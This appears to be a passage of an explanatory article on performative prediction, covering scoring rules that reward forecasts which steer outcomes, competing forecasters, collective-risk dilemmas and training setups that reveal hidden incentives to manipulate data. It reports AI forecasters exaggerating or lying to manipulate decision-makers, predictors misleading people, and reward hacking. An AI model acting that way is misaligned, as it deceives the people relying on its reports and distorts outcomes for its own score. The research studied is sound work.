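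Moving that result to second place lowers its click rate by 0.19, so Google's performative power over this outcome is at least 0.19. It could be higher because changes in opposite directions cancel in an average click rate, whereas performative power includes them all. Considering more alternatives could also add one with a larger effect. For example, including a move to third place raises the lower bound to 0.27.

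Performative power is the most that a forecaster can change a chosen outcome by switching from its current action, whereas the sensitivity ε limits how far the whole data distribution moves per unit change in the parameters. For the coin at the stable model, the forecaster can change the frequency of heads after X = +1 by at most 0.067, by switching to θ = 0. Measuring θ in units one tenth as large would reduce ε from 0.25 to 0.025 but leave this maximum at 0.067. If only models between 0.2 and 0.3 were available, ε would still be 0.25, but the maximum would fall to 0.017.

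The click rates therefore can't show whether retraining a search engine would converge. Calculating ε would also require knowing how far the ranking model's parameters must move to swap two results. A tiny change in the parameters could swap two results with almost equal scores and move 19 percent of the clicks, but even a large change might have no effect if the scores are far apart.

Performative power limits how much a deployer can gain by steering. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner bound the performative risk of a model that best fits the data from an earlier deployment. Under suitable assumptions, this risk exceeds the optimum by at most a constant times the deployer's performative power, calculated for whole records and all available models. A deployer with no such power can therefore do no better than fit current conditions. The search experiment cannot establish that a firm has no such power,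 because it provides only a lower bound, for one outcome and a few arrangements.

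## Whether the optimum is the right aim

A deployer can lower its performative risk by learning (fitting the current data better) or by steering (changing the data). Hardt and Mendler-Dünner separate the two by writing the performative risk of a new model θ, when the current model is φ, as

PR(θ) = DPR(φ, θ) + [PR(θ) − DPR(φ, θ)].

The first term is the new model's loss on the current data. The bracket is how much that loss changes once the data respond to the new model. If φ is stable, no new model can lower the first term, so any reduction in performative risk has to come from the bracket. When the coin's forecaster switches from the stable model to the optimal one, the loss on the current data rises by 0.018, and the coin's response then lowers the loss by 0.027.

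A deployer who prefers the optimal model to a stable one is therefore choosing to steer the people the model makes predictions about, and whether that is a good idea depends on how it affects them.

### When steering is useful

The argument for aiming at the optimum is that the performative risk is the loss that actually occurs, so a deployer who settles for a stable model may incur more loss than necessary in every round.

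A system's purpose can also be to steer the outcomes it predicts. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) gives the example of a program that warns drivers of imminent collisions. If the warnings work, the drivers brake and the collisions don't happen.

Aiming at the optimum also lets a deployer anticipate gaming. Suppose a college predicts applicants' ability from a test score that would equal their ability if nobody had coaching. Ability has a variance of 1. The more weight θ the college puts on the score, the more coaching applicants buy, and coaching helps some more than others. It adds differences with a standard deviation of θ that have nothing to do with ability. If the college corrects for the average effect of coaching, its expected squared error is

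(1 − θ)² + θ⁴.

Retraining settles at a weight of 0.68 on the score, where the error is 0.318. The optimal weight is 0.59, where the error is 0.289. The lower weight gives applicants less reason to pay for coaching, so both the college and its applicants may prefer the optimum.

In other cases the college's accuracy costs applicants money. Suppose applicants will buy coaching that raises their score by up to 2 points if that gets them in, and the college wants to admit everyone whose true score is at least 5. The most accurate cutoff is then 7, so qualified applicants with true scores between 5 and 7 have to buy coaching to get in. Researchers call the cost to qualified people the social burden. According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, the standard assumption that applicants are perfectly rational leads to optimal rules with the highest social burden within a broad class of assumptions about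 behaviour.

### Scoring a forecast that affects the event

The argument for stability is stronger when people use the forecast itself to make decisions. Someone who reads that an event has an 80 percent chance will plan badly if such events happen 68 percent of the time.

A scoring rule rewards a forecaster based on the forecast and the outcome. The rule is strictly proper if, for an event that the forecast can't affect, reporting the true probability earns a higher expected score than any other report. Negative squared loss is strictly proper, and so is the logarithm of the probability assigned to the actual outcome. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues studied what these rules reward when the forecast does affect the event. Their forecaster may be a human expert or an "oracle AI", a proposed AI system that only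 makes predictions.

Let f(p) be the probability of the event after the forecaster publishes p. A forecast is self-consistent if f(p) = p. Under a strictly proper scoring rule, the self-consistent forecasts are exactly the performatively stable ones.

Suppose an analyst publishes the probability that a chain of shops will go bankrupt. Suppliers who read a high figure demand cash in advance, which makes bankruptcy more likely. If the analyst publishes p, the chain goes bankrupt with probability f(p) = 0.36 + 0.4p.

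| Published forecast | Actual probability | Expected squared loss |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 70% | 64% | 0.234 |
| 80% | 68% | 0.232 |
| 90% | 72% | 0.234 |

The only self-consistent forecast is 60 percent, but 80 percent has the lowest loss. The analyst exaggerates for the same reason that the coin's optimal model forecasts 90 percent.

Choosing another proper scoring rule does not generally solve the problem. Let G(p) be the expected score for honestly reporting p when the true probability is p. For any strictly proper rule, G is strictly convex, and a forecaster who reports p when the true probability is q expects a score of

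G(p) + G′(p) × (q − p).

The expected score of a forecast p, when the true probability is q, is the height at q of the line tangent to the curve G at p. Raising a self-consistent forecast slightly loses almost no score through inaccuracy, but it moves the true probability f(p) at the rate f′(p), so the expected score changes at the rate G′(p) × f′(p). A self-consistent forecast strictly between 0 and 1 can therefore have the best score only if G is flat there or the forecast has no influence on the true probability there. With squared loss, G is flat only at 50 percent. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that if f is drawn at random from a suitably smooth distribution, the probability of such a coincidence is zero.

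### How inaccurate the best-scoring forecast can be

For an event that either happens or doesn't, their bound on the inaccuracy of the best-scoring forecast is

|p − f(p)| ≤ L × |G′(p)| / G″(p),

where L is the most that the true probability can change per unit change in the forecast. If L is below 1, there is a single self-consistent forecast, and the best-scoring one is at most 1/(1 − L) times this bound away from it. With squared loss, the bound is L times the distance between the forecast and 50 percent. For the analyst, it is 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12, exactly the gap between 80 and 68 percent.

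When the forecast influences the outcome more strongly, the best-scoring forecast can be 0 or 100 percent. If f(p) = 0.24 + 0.6p, the self-consistent forecast is still 60 percent, but the analyst gets the best score by announcing that bankruptcy is certain, even though it then happens 84 percent of the time.

The formula also implies that a rule for which G curves sharply compared with its slope would keep the error small. If G(p) = e^(Kp), the ratio of slope to curvature is 1/K everywhere. With K = 40, the analyst's best forecast in the original example falls from 80 to 61.7 percent, and the true probability is then 60.7 percent. But the penalty for a given error grows with e^(Kp). It is almost 800 times as large when the true probability is two thirds as when it is one half, so a forecaster would have little reason to be careful when the probability is one half. Oesterheld and colleagues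 proved that any rule guaranteeing a small error has this kind of imbalance, which grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks.

With three or more outcomes, even this remedy fails. For any proper rule, they construct a response that makes every nearly accurate forecast worse than some inaccurate one. When influence is weak, their proof shows an unavoidable error of only about 1 percent of L, so a good rule might still keep errors small.

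They also simulated forecasts of five outcomes under squared loss, with 948 randomly generated linear responses. On average, the best-scoring forecast was 0.10 away from the true probabilities, which is like overstating one outcome by 7 percentage points and understating another by 7. The location of the self-consistent forecast predicted the error better than the strength of the influence did. These figures depend on how the researchers generated the responses, so we can't infer from them how large the errors would be for real forecasts.

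### Training on outcomes as given

The incentive to exaggerate disappears if training uses a stop-gradient objective, which treats the outcome's probability as a constant. For the analyst, the slope of the expected score is then 2 × (f(p) − p), which is zero only at the self-consistent forecast. Starting from 80 percent with a step size of 0.25, training moves the forecast to 74, 69.8 and 66.9 percent, and eventually to 60.

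Ordinary training by gradient steps on past outcomes already has this objective, so developers don't have to add a stop-gradient. But under the same scoring rule, a program that tries many forecasts, records the average score after each one and keeps the best will settle on 80 percent. What a program learns therefore depends on the training method as well as the scoring rule.

Oesterheld and colleagues describe two other arrangements that favour self-consistent forecasts. The first compares the forecaster's results with those of an imaginary expert who knows how likely each event is once the forecaster has made its report. The forecaster can match this expert in the long run only if its average error shrinks to zero. The second is a prediction market, where prices come close to a self-consistent forecast if each trader has little influence on them.

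They warn that a training objective does not determine how a system will behave later, because the learning process may fail to converge, or the trained system may pursue a different objective when it makes new kinds of predictions.

### Several self-consistent forecasts

A rule that produces self-consistent forecasts may still leave a choice between them. In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, a newspaper's AI system forecasts whether savers will rush to withdraw their money from a bank. Some readers withdraw theirs if a run looks likely, and the probability of a run becomes

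f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

If the forecaster announces a 10, 60 or 90 percent chance of a bank run, the run then has that probability. A forecaster who wants the best score would never choose 60 percent from these three, because honest forecasts score better near the ends of the scale. Under squared loss, 10 and 90 percent tie. If the lowest forecast were 15 percent instead of 10, the forecaster would prefer 90 percent, which makes a run likely. If the forecast doesn't have to match the resulting probability, the forecaster gets the best score in the original example by announcing that a run is certain. The run then happens 94.6 percent of the time, and the expected loss is 0.054, compared with 0.090 for an honest forecast of 10 percent.

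Retraining has no such bias, but its result depends on the starting forecast. It leads to 10 percent if that forecast is below 60 percent, and to 90 percent if it is above. A newspaper that starts forecasting during a panic could therefore keep the panic going with perfectly calibrated forecasts.

One reply is to use such a system only where there is a single self-consistent forecast with acceptable consequences, but this requires knowing a good deal about f. Another is to ask the system what would happen if nobody saw the forecast. The system then can't gain by influencing the event, but if the newspaper publishes the answer, readers can't rely on it as a forecast of what will happen.

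*Predicting perverse donors* raises the further concern that a powerful AI forecaster could make a prediction that comes true because it leads people to do something nobody had thought of. How serious this is depends on whether such strange predictions are more self-confirming than ordinary ones, and on how well the forecaster can search for them.

### Forecasters who compete

The decision-maker could also ask for a separate forecast for each available action. The forecast affects the outcome only through what people do in response, so fixing the action removes the forecast's influence. But the forecaster can then gain by influencing which action the decision-maker takes.

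*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) illustrates this with an example from Othman and Sandholm. Suppose project A succeeds with probability 50 percent and project B with probability 25 percent, and the decision-maker picks the one with the better forecast. Under the logarithmic rule, if the expert is honest, the decision-maker picks A and the expert's expected score is −0.693. If the expert claims that A has only a 20 percent chance, the decision-maker picks B, whose outcome is easier to predict, and the expert's expected score rises to −0.562. The decision-maker never tries A, so the lie is not discovered. Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can remove this incentive to lie if there is one expert and the decision-maker always takes the action with the best forecast.

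Hudson showed that when two or more forecasters compete, the decision-maker takes the best action in every equilibrium, and all forecasts for that action are honest. Each forecaster receives its own score minus the average score of the others, and the decision-maker judges each action by the most favourable forecast for it. Suppose action A has a 50 percent chance of a good outcome, but both forecasters claim 20 percent, so the decision-maker picks B, whose outcome is easier to predict. Both forecasters get a net score of zero, so neither gains from the easier prediction. If one of them corrected its forecast for A to 50 percent, the decision-maker would pick A, and the honest forecaster would beat the other by 0.223 on average.

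The theorem assumes that all the forecasters know the true probabilities. If one of them knows less, the incentive to manipulate can return. Suppose an expert competes with someone who gives both projects a 50 percent chance, and the decision-maker averages their forecasts (a rule that also works for two equally informed forecasters). If the expert reports honestly, the decision-maker picks A and the expert's net score is zero. If the expert instead claims 20 percent for A, A's average falls to 35 percent, below B's 37.5 percent, so the decision-maker picks B and the expert's net score rises to 0.131.

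Forecasts for actions not taken are also less reliable, because the forecasters have only a weak reason to be accurate about them, though no reason to lie. A rule that always picks an action on which the forecasters disagree would fix this in theory, but a little noise in the forecasts could then make the decision-maker choose a terrible action.

Hudson also tested competition in a small simulated environment. Training with the competitive score prevented models from learning to manipulate the decision-maker. It also removed manipulation from models that had already learned it, faster and more completely than taking away the reward for manipulating did.

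Competition between forecasters doesn't determine which self-consistent forecast they give when there are no separate actions to ask about. In the bank-run example, two identical forecasters would get a net score of zero whether they both forecast 10 percent or 90 percent, so they would have no reason to prefer or avoid the run.

### Accurate forecasts that make people worse off

Low loss and calibration don't measure whether people like the outcome. In *Performative Prediction on Games and Mechanism Design*, Góis, Mofakhami and colleagues (2024) studied a collective-risk dilemma, a simple model of problems such as climate change, where a group needs enough people to contribute. They showed that the search for a stable, accurate forecast can lead to one of the worst outcomes available.

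Each person starts with one unit of wealth and can cooperate at a cost of c. If the number of people who cooperate falls below a threshold, everyone loses their wealth with probability r, which is higher than c. A selfish person cooperates only if their contribution would bring the group to the threshold. A predictor publishes a forecast of who will cooperate, and everyone believes it. The predictor then retrains by using what people did as its next forecast.

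Suppose there are ten people and five have to cooperate.

| People forecast to cooperate | What happens | Later forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Each of the five sees that they are needed and cooperates | 5 |
| 4 | The other six each expect to be the missing fifth and cooperate, while the original four stop | 6, then 0 |
| Any other number | Nobody expects to make the difference, so nobody cooperates | 0 |

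If every starting number from 0 to 10 is equally likely, cooperation collapses in 10 cases out of 11. With c = 0.2 and r = 0.4, people keep 0.6 on average after a collapse, compared with 0.9 when exactly five cooperate. The forecasts for both outcomes are perfectly accurate, so accuracy alone gives no reason to prefer one. As with evolutionarily stable strategies, a stable outcome isn't necessarily good for the group.

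Góis and colleagues proved that in large groups where everyone affects everyone else, retraining ends with no cooperation after at most two rounds. The probability of an exception shrinks in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of people. They describe the lack of cooperation as minimizing welfare because they count all outcomes below the threshold as equally bad, though average welfare would be slightly lower if a few people cooperated without reaching the threshold.

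In some networks, no accurate forecast leads to success. For example, suppose three people are in a line, and each person's group consists of that person and their neighbours. Each group needs two thirds of its members to cooperate, so the groups at the ends need both of their members and the middle group needs two of its three. If the predictor announces that all three will cooperate, the middle person sees that the other two are enough for the middle group and stops cooperating, so the groups at the ends fail. The only forecast that comes true is that nobody cooperates. To get all three to cooperate, the predictor would have to mislead the middle person.

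People may stop believing a predictor that misleads them. In a second version of the model, each person's trust rises or falls with the accuracy of past forecasts. For the line of three, Góis and colleagues found settings in which a predictor that maximizes long-run success sometimes lets cooperation fail and correctly forecasts the failure. It does this because the correct forecast restores enough trust for it to mislead the middle person again.

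They also trained neural networks as predictors for simulated networks of 20 people. Unless the threshold was very low (20 or 30 percent), the predictors that maximized accuracy produced very little cooperation. Predictors that maximized welfare produced more cooperation but were less accurate. However, they were trained using the exact rule by which the simulated people made decisions, an advantage that real forecasters lack.

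The results come from a model of selfish people who calculate perfectly, so they show that accurate forecasting can do this kind of harm, but not how often it does. Góis and colleagues reject deliberately false forecasts as unethical, but argue that when several forecasts would come true, whoever picks one also picks an outcome. They relate this to a philosophical debate in which Khosrowi distinguishes two views of forecasts that affect events. On one view, forecasters should look for stable, accurate predictions. On the other, we should judge forecasts partly by their consequences, which brings moral values into the choice of a model. The ten-person example suggests that choosing a model involves moral values on the first view too.

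### Training that rewards steering by accident

Developers who decide against steering may still end up with a system that steers. Hudson lists several ways this could happen without anyone calculating how the data respond to predictions. A model might search for predictions with high expected scores, developers might select among competing models by their results, or a model trained on historical data might later infer that it can influence the outcome.

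Krueger and colleagues tested the effect of selection. They call an incentive present if some behaviour would improve performance, and hidden if the learner would not learn that behaviour even with unlimited capacity and training. Changing the training method can reveal a hidden incentive even when the loss function stays the same.

In one test, a program repeatedly predicts two random numbers with a mean of zero, so it should predict zero for both. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the variance of the first drops to zero in the next round. If that variance is normally 1, predicting just above 0.5 every round adds about 0.25 to the average squared error on the second number and removes 1 from the error on the first. Ordinary gradient descent doesn't learn to do this, because each step reduces only the current loss.

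The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many copies of a program in parallel. At regular intervals it replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth and randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. A copy that happens to predict more than 0.5 gets easier data, scores better and is therefore more likely to be copied. With large populations, the programs often learned to predict the second number less accurately to control the first.

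The second test is a prisoner's dilemma that a program plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers the program's reward by 0.5 in the current round and raises it by 1 in the next. The program's objective is to maximize only its immediate reward, so it should always defect. Programs trained without the outer selection step almost always defected, but population-based training, which adds that step, often produced cooperation, especially with large populations and short intervals between selections.

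Cooperation also had a cause besides selection. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the reward of each action, cooperated 80 to 90 percent of the time in three of five runs, although it also considered only immediate rewards. The program usually repeated its last move, so most of its cooperative moves came right after another one, when rewards were higher. It therefore credited the current move with the effect of the previous one.

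In a third experiment, a simulated news service recommended articles to several types of users. Seeing an article increased a user's interest in its topic, and users who liked their recommendations came back more often. With population-based training, the service became accurate sooner, but users' interests also changed faster and further, and the mix of users changed faster. Above 60 percent accuracy, recommenders with population-based training caused more change than equally accurate ones without it. Below 60 percent, they caused less, which suggests that only fairly good predictors could exploit the incentive. Because the researchers programmed how users responded, the experiment is evidence about the training method, not about real readers.

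As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues moved the programs between separate copies of the environment, so that one program's work to make the data easier benefited the next program to arrive. This reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level of ordinary training in most versions of the first two tests. But with ten programs and selection after every step, the programs still cooperated up to 20 percent of the time in the prisoner's dilemma. The remedy also did not work for the news service.

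The same incentive can arise when people rate a system's output, because changing what people like is one way to get better ratings. For generative models, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner cite 2024 work by Pan and colleagues that illustrates how a model's influence on its surroundings can encourage reward hacking, where the model raises its measured reward in ways its designers did not intend. Accuracy tests do not detect the resulting harm to others.
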